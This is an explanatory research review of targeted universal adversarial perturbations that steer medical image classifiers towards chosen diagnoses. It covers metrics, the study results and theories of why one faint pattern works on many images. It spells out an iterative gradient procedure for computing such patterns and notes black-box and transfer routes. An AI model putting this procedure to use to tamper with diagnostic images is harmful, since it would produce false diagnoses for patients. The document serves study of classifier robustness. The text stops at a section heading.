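# Targeted universal adversarial perturbations in medical image classifiers, and the risk of an outsider steering diagnoses

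## What is a targeted universal perturbation?

A targeted universal perturbation is a single faint pattern that makes an image classifier return a class the attacker chose in advance when it is added to almost any image. An image classifier is a trained model that assigns each image to one of a fixed set of classes. In medicine, those classes are diagnoses. A pattern built for a chest X-ray classifier might make it return "pneumonia" for both healthy and sick patients, while the X-rays look much the same. Researchers first produced such patterns in 2017 for photographs of everyday objects and have tried them on medical images since 2020.

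### From pixels to a diagnosis

A computer stores a greyscale image as a grid of numbers, each giving the brightness of one pixel from 0 (black) to 255 (white). Most of the medical classifiers in this research are convolutional neural networks, which Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues (2018) explain for radiologists in *Convolutional neural networks*. The early layers slide small grids of weights across the image and record where simple features such as edges occur. Later layers combine these into more complex features, and the last layer produces one number per class. The softmax function rescales those numbers into scores between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. If an X-ray scores 0.08 for "normal" and 0.92 for "pneumonia", the classifier returns "pneumonia".

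Training sets the weights. A loss function measures how far the scores are from the correct labels, and its gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so the training program moves each weight slightly in the opposite direction. Adversarial attacks hold the weights fixed and calculate the gradient for the pixels instead, which shows how to change the image to raise the score for a given class.

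A system that checks for one finding usually raises an alert when its score exceeds a threshold. A false positive is an alert for a patient without the condition, and a false negative is a missing alert for a patient who has it. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags, TP / (TP + FN). Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, TN / (TN + FP). Here TP, FN, TN and FP are the numbers of true positives, false negatives, true negatives and false positives.

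Sensitivity and specificity trade off against each other, sometimes sharply. *Threshold optimization in AI chest radiography analysis* (Rudolph, Huemmer and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that looks for consolidations, dense patches of lung that can mean pneumonia. On the X-rays of 200 hospital outpatients, the vendor's threshold gave a sensitivity of 53.2% and a specificity of 86.9%. With a lower threshold on the same images, sensitivity rose to 97.9% and specificity fell to 29.4%.

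### What a change of 2% means

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, computed to make a classifier err. If x is the image and ρ the change, the classifier receives x + ρ. Hayes and Danezis (2017) note in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* that no available distance accurately captures what people perceive as different. Researchers approximate it with two norms. The L2 norm of a perturbation is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, which is the Euclidean distance between the original image and the altered one. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single pixel. Perturbation size is the norm of the perturbation as a percentage of the average norm of an image in the dataset.

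The chest X-rays in *Universal adversarial attacks on deep neural networks for medical image classification* (Hirano, Minagi and Takemoto, 2021) were 299 by 299 pixels, with an average L-infinity norm of 253 and an average L2 norm of 40,738. A 2% limit under L-infinity means that no pixel may change by more than about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. Under L2, the same 2% limits the norm of the whole perturbation to about 815, which is less than 3 steps per pixel if all 89,401 pixels change equally.

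But a norm limit is only a stand-in for invisibility and doesn't guarantee it. The L2 norm doesn't require an even spread, so the same limit would allow a pattern that turned ten pixels from black to white and changed no others, which a viewer might well notice. The two kinds of 2% also differ in strength, since a pattern that moved every pixel by the full 5 steps would measure about 3.7% under L2.

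### Four kinds of attack

An attacker must compute an image-specific perturbation anew for each image, whereas a universal perturbation is a single pattern that works on most images. Either kind can be targeted, which means it makes the classifier predict a class the attacker has chosen, or non-targeted, which means any wrong class will do. Poursaeed, Katsman and colleagues (2017) describe all four combinations in *Generative Adversarial Perturbations*.

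COVID-Net is an open-source classifier that sorts chest X-rays into "normal", "pneumonia" (from causes other than COVID-19) and "COVID-19". *Vulnerability of deep neural networks for detecting COVID-19 cases* (Hirano, Koga and Takemoto, 2020) reported the first medical experiment with targeted universal perturbations, which used COVID-Net. The table shows how the kinds of attack differ by describing what a successful attack of each kind would do to COVID-Net.

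| | Non-targeted | Targeted at "COVID-19" |
|---|---|---|
| **Image-specific** | The attacker computes a pattern for one patient's normal X-ray. The classifier returns "pneumonia" or "COVID-19", whichever is easier to reach. The next patient needs a new pattern. | The attacker computes a pattern for one patient's normal X-ray, and the classifier returns "COVID-19". The next patient needs a new pattern. |
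| **Universal** | One pattern goes onto every X-ray. Most come back with a wrong class, which the attacker has not chosen. | One pattern goes onto every X-ray. Nearly all come back as "COVID-19", whatever the patient has. |

The attacks in the lower two cells can look alike in practice. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) found that non-targeted universal patterns tend to push images into a few "dominant" classes. With COVID-Net, the dominant class was "COVID-19". But only a targeted attack lets the attacker choose the class beforehand. In a non-targeted attack, the dominant class is a by-product of the computation and can change with the model. When Hirano and colleagues (2021) used the same kind of non-targeted attack on two retinal scan classifiers, one classified most images as one eye disease and the other classified most of them as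 another.

### Why this amounts to control

An image-specific attack is laborious to carry out on more than a handful of patients. As Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues point out, each new image requires solving a new optimisation problem with full knowledge of the model. With a universal pattern, the attacker does the hard computation only once. A small piece of software could then alter each image with one addition per pixel, without any access to the classifier.

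The pattern does not depend on the image, so the attacker also does not need to look at the scan or know anything about the patient, including whether they are ill. An X-ray that the classifier would already have put in the chosen class normally stays there when the pattern is added.

The attacker chooses which diagnosis a targeted universal perturbation pushes the classifier towards. If a pattern aimed at "pneumonia" worked every time, sensitivity would rise to 100% and specificity would fall to zero, because every healthy patient would become a false positive. If a pattern aimed at "normal" worked every time, specificity would rise to 100% and sensitivity would fall to zero, because every case of pneumonia would be missed. In both cases, the classifier's answer would carry no information about the patient. Setting the alert threshold extremely low or high would have the same effect, but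 that requires access to the system's settings, while an attacker using the pattern only has to alter the images. In their COVID-Net study, Hirano and colleagues concluded that a third party could control such a system and produce both false positives and false negatives.

"Control" is a fair word for this, although each pattern pushes the classifier in only one direction. An attacker who wanted some patients to test positive and others negative would need two patterns and a way to decide which image gets which, which would again require knowing something about the patients. In every case, someone must also get the pattern into the images before the classifier receives them.

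Computing the pattern takes some access to a classifier. A white-box attacker can read the classifier's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker sees at most the class it returns and its scores. Hayes and Danezis assume the attacker has white-box access and the training images, which they describe as a worst case. Such access was close to ordinary for COVID-Net, because its developers had published the models and directions for assembling the dataset.

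Closed systems are harder to attack, but attacks on them are possible in principle. An attacker can estimate useful pixel changes from the scores that a system returns, or compute a perturbation on a different model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on the target system. *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems* (2018) used the second method, with a stand-in model that had the same architecture as the target system.

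### Counting successes

Two rates measure how well these attacks work. Write C(x) for the class that the classifier returns for image x, ρ for the pattern, y for the target class and X for the set of test images. Hirano and colleagues (2021) define the rates as follows:

Targeted success rate = (number of images in X for which C(x + ρ) = y) / (number of images in X)

Fooling rate = (number of images in X for which C(x + ρ) ≠ C(x)) / (number of images in X)

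The fooling rate, used for non-targeted attacks, is the share of images whose predicted class changes when the perturbation is added, whether or not the original prediction was correct. The COVID-Net paper instead defines it as the share of perturbed images that are misclassified, which would count the classifier's ordinary mistakes as successes for the attacker. The paper's figures probably count changed predictions, though. The smaller COVID-Net model misclassified 7.4% of clean test images, yet the paper gives a fooling rate of 0.4% for one of its faint random patterns. Under the paper's definition, that pattern would have had to correct nearly all the model's errors.

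The targeted success rate can mislead in a different way, because it counts every image the classifier assigns to the target class, including those that belong there. The chest X-ray test set in the 2021 study held 270 normal images and 270 pneumonia images. A perfect classifier would label 270 of the 540 images "pneumonia" without an attack, so a pattern that had no effect would still score a targeted success rate of 50%, which is the baseline rate.

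Errors by the classifier barely move it. With two classes of equal size, the share of images labelled "pneumonia" is

½ × sensitivity + ½ × (1 − specificity) = ½ + ½ × (sensitivity − specificity),

so the baseline departs from 50% by only half the gap between sensitivity and specificity. In an accurate classifier that gap is small. Random patterns of the same size as the real ones, which the study used as a control, gave rates of about 47% to 54% on these X-rays.

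Baselines elsewhere depend on the mix of images. The study's retinal scans had four equally common classes, so the baseline for each was about 25%. Its skin images were mostly ordinary moles, so the baseline was about 65% for "mole" and about 10% for "melanoma", and a 90% success rate shows a much larger effect for melanoma. A rough correction is to subtract the baseline from the success rate and divide by one minus the baseline. If the images already in the target class stayed there, this gives the share of the other images that the pattern moved into it. A 90% success rate becomes 80% with a 50% baseline and 89% with a 10% baseline.

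Before any attack, the share of images that a classifier assigns to the target class may be far lower in a clinic than in the balanced test sets used in research. The system that Rudolph and colleagues studied raised an alert for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, in 4.6% of 3,619 outpatient X-rays at the vendor's threshold. An attack aimed at "pneumothorax" in that clinic would start from about 5%, and nearly every success would be a new false positive.

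Fooling rates can also be misleading in two-class tests. A perturbation that pushes every image into one class changes the answer only for the half that started in the other, so its fooling rate is about 50%. Two of the seven networks in the 2021 study had chest X-ray fooling rates near 50% for this reason. They were giving the same answer for most patients, even though their fooling rates made them look like the most robust of the seven.

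### Where the idea came from

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced universal perturbations in a 2016 preprint. They tested six networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. For each network, they computed one pattern that changed no pixel by more than 10 brightness steps. Depending on the network, the pattern changed the answer for between 78% and 94% of images that had not been used to compute it. These attacks were all non-targeted.

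Targeted versions followed within about a year. Hayes and Danezis, and separately Poursaeed and colleagues, trained a second neural network to generate the pattern. In *Simple iterative method for generating targeted universal adversarial perturbations*, Hirano and Takemoto (2019) instead adapted the 2016 procedure, which needs no second network, to build the pattern image by image. They expected this to take less computation but left the comparison for later. On ImageNet, patterns of 8% size made classifiers assign roughly 60% to 90% of test images to the chosen class, against under 1% for random patterns. The method succeeded more easily on a dataset with only ten classes, which they attribute partly to the smaller number of wrong classes, and medical classifiers often have fewer than ten.

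Hirano and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the Kyushu Institute of Technology in Japan, then turned to medicine. They posted the COVID-Net experiment in May 2020 and published it in a journal that December. The broader study of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays followed in January 2021. In both, patterns of a few per cent could steer most test images towards a chosen diagnosis. Earlier attacks on medical classifiers had relied on image-specific perturbations or on conspicuous patches on the image.

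Others have since studied universal attacks on medical images. *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis* (2023) lists several from 2021 and 2022, including one black-box attack. In *Universal and transferable attacks on pathology foundation models using microscopic perturbations* (2026), Wang, Yang and colleagues computed a single pattern on one large general-purpose model for tissue images and used it to degrade six others, without access to their weights or gradients. The pattern is non-targeted, meaning that it disrupts the features a model extracts from the tissue without steering the model towards a particular diagnosis.

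## How is one pattern found, and why does it work on many images?

The targeted patterns in the COVID-Net experiment were made with a procedure that Hirano and Takemoto published in 2019. The procedure builds one pattern from many small steps, each of which moves some image into the target class. It doesn't guarantee that a faint pattern can do this for almost every image. In a simple linear classifier, a given pattern shifts every image's score by the same amount. Researchers were surprised that one pattern could also work on many images in deep networks, and they have since proposed several explanations, some better supported than others.

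### Building the pattern image by image

The procedure needs a set X of images, a target class y, a limit ξ on the norm of the pattern, and a classifier whose gradients the attacker can compute. The pattern ρ starts at zero. The program then goes through the images in random order and treats each image x as follows:

1. It classifies x + ρ, the image with the current pattern. If the classifier already returns y, the program leaves the pattern alone and moves on.
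2. If not, it computes a small extra change ψ that lowers the loss for class y on this image.
3. It classifies x + ρ + ψ. If the classifier now returns y, the program adds ψ to the pattern. Otherwise it discards ψ.
4. If the new pattern exceeds the limit, the program replaces it with the nearest pattern inside the limit.

After each pass through the images, the program measures the targeted success rate on X. It stops when the rate reaches 100% or after a preset number of passes.

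Step 2 uses the fast gradient sign method, a standard one-step attack. Under the L-infinity norm, the extra change is

ψ = −ε · sign(∇ₓL(x + ρ, y)),

and under the L2 norm it is

ψ = −ε · ∇ₓL(x + ρ, y) / ‖∇ₓL(x + ρ, y)‖₂.

Here L is the loss, ∇ₓL is its gradient with respect to the pixels, and ε is the size of the step. The minus sign makes the loss for class y fall. The sign function keeps only the direction of each pixel's change, so every pixel moves by the same amount.

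Step 4 is a projection. If v is the oversized pattern and p the norm in use, then

project(v) = the v′ that minimises ‖v − v′‖₂ subject to ‖v′‖ₚ ≤ ξ.

Under L-infinity, this cuts every pixel change larger than ξ back to ξ. Under L2, it shrinks the whole pattern evenly. For example, if the pattern's norm is 1,000 and the limit is 815, every pixel change is multiplied by 0.815.

Because ψ is small, only images already within one step of the target class can pass the test in step 3 and contribute to the pattern at the start. Each accepted step also shifts all the other images, which may bring more of them close enough to contribute but can also undo earlier gains. The program checks for success before it projects, and it does not recheck earlier images until the next pass. Several passes are therefore usually necessary, and the success rate can settle below 100%.

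The non-targeted procedure of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues uses the same loop, but it adds the smallest change that moves the image across the nearest boundary, whatever class lies on the other side. Hirano and Takemoto replaced that calculation with a gradient step towards a chosen class and changed the tests in steps 1 and 3 to match. In the COVID-Net study, Hirano and colleagues used gradient steps for the non-targeted patterns too, because these steps take less computation.

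### Results on everyday photographs

Hirano and Takemoto first tried the procedure on CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels, in ten classes such as "airplane", "cat" and "truck". They attacked two networks, each about 91% accurate, and computed the patterns on 10,000 training images. Patterns of 5% size under L2 moved more than 80% of 10,000 test images into the target class, compared with a baseline of about 10%. If a 5% pattern spread its changes evenly, each colour value would change by 6 to 7 of the 255 brightness steps. Above 10% size, the success rate was close to 100%.

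ImageNet was harder. The table gives targeted success rates on 10,000 test images for three networks and three target classes. The first figure in each cell is for patterns of 6% size, and the second is for patterns of 8%.

| Target class | VGG-16 | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golf ball | 57.6% / 80.6% | 55.2% / 80.1% | 66.5% / 89.8% |
| Broccoli | 29.0% / 59.5% | 30.5% / 59.4% | 46.6% / 73.9% |
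| Stone wall | 46.7% / 74.5% | 48.1% / 72.9% | 74.4% / 91.3% |

The difficulty of a targeted attack depends a good deal on both the target class and the network. Broccoli was the hardest target on all three networks, and ResNet-50 was easier to attack than the two VGG networks for all three targets. Three classes out of 1,000 are too few to show how widely difficulty varies across targets.

The rates on the 40,000 images used to compute each pattern were at most 1.2 percentage points higher than those on the test images, so the patterns were not fitted to particular photographs. Hirano and Takemoto also noticed that the patterns seemed to show the shapes of the target objects when the contrast was turned up. At normal contrast, the patterns were almost invisible except on whitish images.

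### Other ways to compute a pattern

Most later methods do without the image-by-image loop. They take a batch of images, compute the gradient of the average loss over the batch, and move the pattern once for all of them. For a targeted attack, the aim is to find the pattern ρ within the size limit that minimises

the average of L(x + ρ, y) over the images x in X.

*Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares methods on five ImageNet networks, with a limit of 10 brightness steps per pixel. The 2016 procedure changed 82.5% of the answers on average, and the paper's new method changed 95.9%. These attacks are non-targeted, but the gap suggests that success rates from the 2016 procedure, including the medical ones in the next section, may understate what an attacker could now achieve.

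Two other methods of targeted attack existed before Hirano and Takemoto's. In Hayes and Danezis's generative method, the attacker adjusts the weights of a second network that produces the pattern, instead of adjusting the pattern's pixels directly. Poursaeed and colleagues had already used this method to reach a targeted success rate of 52% on an ImageNet network, as Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020) report in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*. Hirano and Takemoto therefore overstate the problem when they argue that the method takes too much computation to use on large image collections such as ImageNet. The other method is the adversarial patch, proposed by Brown and colleagues in 2017, which covers part of the image. The attacker optimises the patch to raise the target class's average score across many positions, rotations and sizes.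 It also works on many images, but anyone who looks at the image can see it.

### Why one pattern is enough in a linear classifier

A linear classifier multiplies each pixel value by a fixed weight and adds up the results. For an image with n pixels, the score is

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b,

and the probability of disease is 1 / (1 + e⁻ˢ). Adding a pattern ρ changes the score to

s + (w₁ρ₁ + w₂ρ₂ + … + wₙρₙ).

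The term in brackets does not contain x, so the pattern shifts the score of every image by the same amount. If no pixel may change by more than ξ, the largest upward shift comes from raising every pixel with a positive weight by ξ and lowering every pixel with a negative weight by ξ. That shift equals ξ times the sum of the weights' absolute values.

That sum can be large even when each weight is tiny. A 299 by 299 greyscale image has 89,401 pixels. Suppose that pixel values run from 0 to 1, that the mean absolute weight is 0.002, and that each pixel may change by 0.02, or about 5 of the 255 brightness steps. The shift is

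0.02 × 89,401 × 0.002 ≈ 3.6.

Adding the pattern moves an image from a score of −2 (a probability of 0.12) to a score of 1.6 (a probability of 0.83). Subtracting it takes an image with a score of 1.6 back to −2, so an attacker who knows the weights gets the false-negative pattern by reversing the sign of the false-positive one.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because the increases and decreases it causes in the score nearly cancel. If all the weights have the same magnitude, a pattern with random signs typically shifts the score by about 0.012. That is less than the shift from a pattern whose signs match the weights by a factor of 299, the square root of the number of pixels. Random patterns are therefore a useful control for separating the effect of a change's size from the effect of its direction.

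Even in a linear model, where the pattern shifts every image's score by the same amount, it does not change every classification. A score of −5 would rise to −1.4, and the image would still be classified as healthy. The success rate depends on how many images have scores close enough to the threshold for the shift to push them across.

A deep network's response to a small change in pixel values depends on the image. The gradient for one X-ray may therefore point in quite a different direction from the gradient for the next, and a pattern that changes the network's answer on one may fail on the other. Experiments have nevertheless found that one pattern can work on most images, both in convolutional networks and in vision transformers, which have no convolutional layers. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) reports that non-targeted universal patterns changed between 83% and 93% of the answers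 from three vision transformers, compared with 95% to 96% for two convolutional networks of comparable size.

### Boundaries that face the same way

One explanation is that the decision boundaries of deep networks are more like those of linear classifiers than one might expect. A decision boundary is the surface in the space of all possible images where the classifier's answer changes. In a two-class linear classifier, this surface is flat, so the shortest way across it is in the same direction from every image on the same side. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues examined how far this holds for CaffeNet, a network trained on ImageNet.

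For each of many images, researchers computed the smallest change that reached the classifier's decision boundary. This change is perpendicular to the boundary, so it shows which way the boundary faces near that image. They put these directions in a matrix and calculated its singular values, which show how many independent directions the matrix effectively contains. The singular values fell off much faster than those of random directions, so most of the boundary directions lay close to a small subspace of the image space, which has about 150,000 dimensions in total.

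They tested the idea on images they had not used to find the subspace. A random pattern from the whole space, at about 4% of the average image norm, changed 10% of the answers. A random pattern of the same size from a subspace of only 100 dimensions changed 38%. Their computed universal pattern, also of that size, changed 85%. The rise from 10% to 38% is good evidence that boundaries near different images share directions. The gap between 38% and 85% shows that the choice of direction within the subspace also matters. They claimed only that the subspace "partly" explains universal patterns.

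*A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) reports that most image-specific perturbations also lay in a small subspace for a simpler dataset of handwritten digits. According to the survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), Moosavi-Dezfooli and his co-authors later refined the theory by showing that many images share directions along which the boundary curves strongly. They argued that these directions play a key role in why one pattern works on many images.

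All this concerns non-targeted patterns. Shared boundary directions explain why adding one pattern can move many images out of their classes, but they don't by themselves explain why a pattern can move images from hundreds of classes into one class the attacker chooses.

### The pattern as a feature of the target class

Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation that fits targeted patterns better. They argue that although people see a perturbed image as a picture with a little noise on it, for the network the pattern functions as the picture and the original image as the noise.

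Their evidence comes from the scores that an ImageNet network computes for its 1,000 classes before the softmax function rescales them. They recorded these scores for an image alone, for a pattern alone, and for the two added together, and then measured how closely the combined scores correlated with each of the others. In their main example, where the pattern targeted "sea lion", the combined scores correlated strongly with those of the pattern and hardly at all with those of the image. When they used moderate random noise instead of the pattern, the correlation with the image stayed at 0.91. An image-specific perturbation alone produced scores similar to those of noise, and it produced the target class only when added to the image for which they had computed it.

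A correlation in a few examples would be weak evidence, but the theory can also be tested. If images are only a background to the pattern, an attacker should be able to compute the pattern on unrelated images. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted patterns for ImageNet networks from the ImageNet training images and from three other photograph collections. On the GoogLeNet network, the average success rate was between 58.9% and 60.0% for all four. Contrary to the theory, plain white images and random noise worked less well, so the background has to look something like a real photograph. Minagi, Hirano and Takemoto (2022), in *Natural Images Allow Universal Adversarial Attacks on Medical Image Classification*, found that everyday photographs can also produce patterns that work against some medical classifiers, so an attacker may not need medical images.

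*Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) measured entropy, a gauge of uncertainty, at each layer of the network. Targeted universal patterns made entropy drop sharply, which the researchers interpret as the network settling on a class at earlier layers than usual. They believe dominant features in the pattern are the cause. The drop is consistent with that explanation, but any pattern that made a network very confident might produce it.

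The most thorough test is by Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*. Using a ten-class version of ImageNet, they found two ways in which targeted universal patterns resemble real features. First, when they tested random patches of a pattern separately, the patches that steered the network best also looked most like the target, such as a bird's head. Second, the patterns kept some of their effect when shifted sideways or vertically, as a real object would, whereas the success rate of image-specific perturbations fell to the chance level of 10% when they were shifted by more than eight pixels.

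But a third experiment, by Park and colleagues, went against expectation. They gave each training image a random target class, added a perturbation aimed at that class, and labelled the image accordingly, so a dog with a "bird" pattern was labelled a bird. The perturbation was therefore the only clue to the label. They then trained new networks on these images and tested them on ordinary ones. Accuracy was 74.5% with image-specific perturbations but only 23.2%, not far above chance, with universal ones. It fell as each perturbation had to work on more images, and was already down to 34.3% for perturbations computed on 16 images at a time.

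The phrase "a feature of the target class" therefore needs qualifying. A universal pattern contains what one particular network treats as overwhelming evidence for a class. Some of that looks like the class to people, but it carries little of the information that would help another network recognise real examples. This fits another of their results, that targeted universal patterns transfer to other networks less well than image-specific perturbations do.

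The two explanations are compatible. The survey *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) presents them side by side. In a linear classifier they are equivalent, because the best pattern under L2 is proportional to the weights, which are both perpendicular to the boundary and the classifier's template for the disease. In a deep network, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues describe the boundary, and Zhang and colleagues describe the template.

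### The pull towards a few dominant classes

Another clue is that non-targeted attacks tend to move images into a few dominant classes. For GoogLeNet, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues drew a graph with an arrow from each class to the class the network assigned to most of its perturbed images. The graph had separate clusters, and most arrows in each cluster led to one class. They suggested, but did not test, that these dominant classes occupy large regions of the image space, so a push in almost any direction is likely to land in one.

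Ye and colleagues measured the effect on nine ImageNet networks. Without an attack, each class accounts for about 0.1% of the images. Under their non-targeted patterns, the most common predicted class accounted for 35% of the images on AlexNet, the least affected network, and 93% on VGG-16 and VGG-19. Each of the nine networks also assigned that same class to the pattern alone, without an image. We would expect this from the feature account, since a non-targeted attack seems to produce a strong feature of some class even though it has no target class.

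They attribute this to neural collapse, a tendency of well-trained networks to represent all images of a class almost identically in the last layers. If a network represents every dog in nearly the same way, a change that works on one dog should work on the rest. One of their experiments supports this explanation. Patterns computed on 1,000 images, one for each class, changed nearly as many answers as patterns computed on 50,000, with a loss of less than one percentage point on each of six networks. But because neural collapse concerns images of the same class, it explains less well why a pattern that changes the answer for dogs also does so for cars and mushrooms.

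The dominant class is the easiest target for a targeted attack, but an attacker can also target many other classes. On VGG-16, whose dominant class was "brain coral", Ye and colleagues reached a targeted success rate of 93.7% for that class and between 72.7% and 83.7% for ten others. On the same classes, the method of Zhang and colleagues reached 91.4% for brain coral and between 24.3% and 82.3% for the others. The method therefore partly determines how much the success rate drops when an attacker targets a class other than the dominant one.

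Classes also differ in how easily a pattern changes the classifier's answer, so a pattern with a high average success rate can still fail on most images from some classes. In the 2019 study of class-wise patterns, a universal pattern changed 46% of VGG-16's answers on average, but fewer than 20% for 77 of the 1,000 classes and more than 80% for 37 classes.

### Are medical classifiers especially easy to steer?

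There is some evidence that medical image classifiers are easier to fool with a single pattern than classifiers of everyday photographs. Hirano and colleagues point out that patterns of 2% size were enough for high success rates against COVID-Net, while comparable rates on everyday photographs required 5% or more. The comparison is rough because COVID-Net has only three classes, which makes a targeted attack easier and raises the baseline success rate.

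Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019) made a related comparison in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, using image-specific, non-targeted attacks. They trained ResNet-50 networks to detect diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs, collapsed lungs in chest X-rays and melanoma in skin images. The networks were 88% to 94% accurate without an attack, but three strong attack methods brought accuracy below 1% without changing any pixel by more than one brightness step. Ma and colleagues report that attacks on everyday photographs typically require more than 8 steps, but that figure comes from a different study that used targeted attacks, which are harder, so the true gap is probably smaller than eightfold.

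Researchers have put forward at least four reasons for the difference, and they vary a great deal in how much testing they have had.

**Images that resemble one another.** Chest X-rays all show the same part of the body in much the same position. Hirano and colleagues suggest that this similarity may place many images close to the decision boundaries, where small changes can alter the answer. The idea is especially plausible for universal patterns, because if all images were identical, a pattern computed for one would work on every other. There is also a hint of this closeness in the controls. Random patterns of 2% size under L2 changed 16% and 22% of the answers of the two COVID-Net models, whereas random patterns of about 4% changed only 10% of CaffeNet's. But the networks could be responsible for that closeness. A proper test would vary the similarity of the images and hold the network,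 the number of classes and the image size constant, which Hirano and colleagues did not do. Later work has repeated the argument, but for universal patterns it is still a conjecture. *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, a paper on malaria microscopy, cites several authors who blame standardised images and similar backgrounds.

Only 152 of the 13,569 training images for COVID-Net showed COVID-19. Hirano and colleagues think this may be why "COVID-19" was the dominant class, and the class proportions support this explanation. A non-targeted attack aims to change the class of as many images as possible. Classifying every training image as "normal" would be wrong for 41% of them, as "pneumonia" for 60%, and as "COVID-19" for 98.9%. At a perturbation size of 2%, the observed fooling rates on the training images were 98.5% for one model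 and 97.4% for the other.

This explains why a non-targeted attack would push images into the rare class, but not why an attack can push them into any class. A dominant class can also appear without imbalance, since Ye and colleagues found strong ones with 50 images in each class. Hirano and colleagues also mention that COVID-Net's developers may have made the "COVID-19" score more sensitive to pixel changes by giving the rare class extra weight in training. Retraining COVID-Net on balanced data, or without the extra weight, would test both ideas, but Hirano and colleagues report no such experiment.

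**High input dimension.** In the linear example, the shift is a sum over pixels, so more pixels allow a bigger shift. Weights normally shrink as images grow, which partly offsets this. If the sum of the squared weights stays the same, the shift grows with the square root of the number of pixels, so going from 32 by 32 pixels to 299 by 299 would multiply it by about nine. Hirano and colleagues list high dimension as a possible cause, based on earlier work on neural networks in general.

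Dimension may help to explain why image classifiers are vulnerable at all, but it can hardly explain why medical classifiers would be more vulnerable than classifiers of photographs. Ma and colleagues note that their medical images were the same size as ImageNet images. A 224-by-224-pixel colour photograph contains 150,528 values, more than the 89,401 in the greyscale X-ray from the example.

The reason Ma and colleagues emphasize most is that the networks are oversized. Medical classifiers often reuse networks designed to distinguish 1,000 kinds of object, although the medical task may involve only two classes and fairly simple visual patterns. Ma and colleagues plotted how the loss changed as they moved away from an image in two adversarial directions. It rose steeply around medical images but stayed almost flat around photographs. From this they inferred that the networks were too complex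 for the task, but they did not vary network size to test whether it caused the steepness. They also suggested that rich biological textures draw the network's attention to irrelevant areas, but conceded that this is only a partial explanation, since some photographs have complex textures too.

*On the role of deep learning model complexity in adversarial robustness* compared medical classifiers of different complexity and found that the simpler ones were more robust. In the more complex ones, images lay closer to the decision boundary. Network size is therefore the best tested of the four reasons, and it offers another explanation for why images lie near the boundary, which Hirano and colleagues attribute to the images being similar. The paper advises developers to choose the least complex model among those that perform equally well on clean images.

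It is less clear whether that advice would protect against targeted universal patterns. COVID-Net came in a small and a large version. At 1% size, non-targeted patterns and those aimed at "COVID-19" worked more often on the large version, while those aimed at "normal" or "pneumonia" worked more often on the small one.

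## How reliably can false positives and false negatives be forced?

An attacker with full access to a classifier can usually force either kind of error on most images, though the headline success rates partly hide the exceptions. Most of the evidence comes from two studies by Hirano and colleagues, a 2020 experiment on COVID-Net and a 2021 study of skin lesions, retinal scans and chest X-rays. In both, the attacker had the model's weights and training images, so the results show what is possible under conditions that strongly favour the attacker.

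### Three kinds of image and seven networks

In the 2021 study, Hirano and colleagues trained 21 classifiers, using seven convolutional networks on each of three public datasets. The skin dataset contains colour photographs in seven classes, including melanoma (a dangerous cancer) and naevus (the ordinary mole). The retinal scans are cross-sections made with light, by optical coherence tomography. They show normal retinas and three conditions: abnormal blood vessels growing beneath the retina (neovascularisation), swelling caused by diabetes, and deposits that mark early macular degeneration (drusen). The chest X-rays show either pneumonia or normal lungs. Without an attack, the classifiers correctly identified an average of 87.3% of the skin images, 95.8% of the retinal scans and 98.4% of the chest X-rays.

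For each classifier, the researchers designed one pattern to push images toward the most serious diagnosis and another to push them toward the healthy or harmless one. They computed the patterns on training images and measured their success on separate test sets of 3,015 skin images, 3,360 retinal scans and 540 chest X-rays. The L2 norm of each pattern was limited to 2% of the images' norm for skin and chest images and 6% for retinal scans, which are much darker and therefore have a smaller norm. If the changes were spread evenly, all three limits would come to about 3 brightness steps per pixel value.

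The table gives the targeted success rates in per cent. The figures in brackets are the rates for random patterns of the same size.

| Network | Melanoma | Naevus | Neovascularisation | Normal retina | Pneumonia | Normal chest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception V3 | 94.4 (12.2) | 93.3 (65.6) | 95.9 (24.8) | 84.1 (25.7) | 93.3 (47.2) | 96.1 (52.8) |
| VGG16 | 40.4 (8.3) | 89.6 (71.7) | 97.7 (24.9) | 32.4 (25.4) | 95.0 (49.8) | 95.6 (50.2) |
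| VGG19 | 64.6 (8.7) | 91.6 (72.1) | 97.5 (24.9) | 41.2 (25.9) | 95.2 (48.3) | 97.6 (51.7) |
| ResNet50 | 92.4 (11.8) | 97.9 (66.5) | 98.5 (24.5) | 84.9 (25.8) | 95.2 (46.5) | 95.7 (53.5) |
| Inception ResNet V2 | 97.3 (16.1) | 92.4 (61.0) | 96.2 (24.7) | 84.5 (25.6) | 93.9 (46.9) | 98.3 (53.1) |
| DenseNet 121 | 90.5 (13.4) | 92.1 (65.2) | 88.1 (24.7) | 41.8 (25.3) | 92.0 (48.1) | 94.8 (51.9) |
| DenseNet 169 | 92.9 (12.2) | 92.9 (65.8) | 92.7 (24.2) | 41.7 (25.0) | 93.1 (48.0) | 95.7 (52.0) |
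| *True share of test images* | *11.1* | *66.9* | *25.0* | *25.0* | *50.0* | *50.0* |

The random patterns gave almost the same rates as no pattern, so Hirano and colleagues could attribute the attack's additional success to its computed structure. Of the 42 success rates, 33 are above 88%, three are about 84% to 85%, and six are between 32% and 65%.

### What a success rate guarantees

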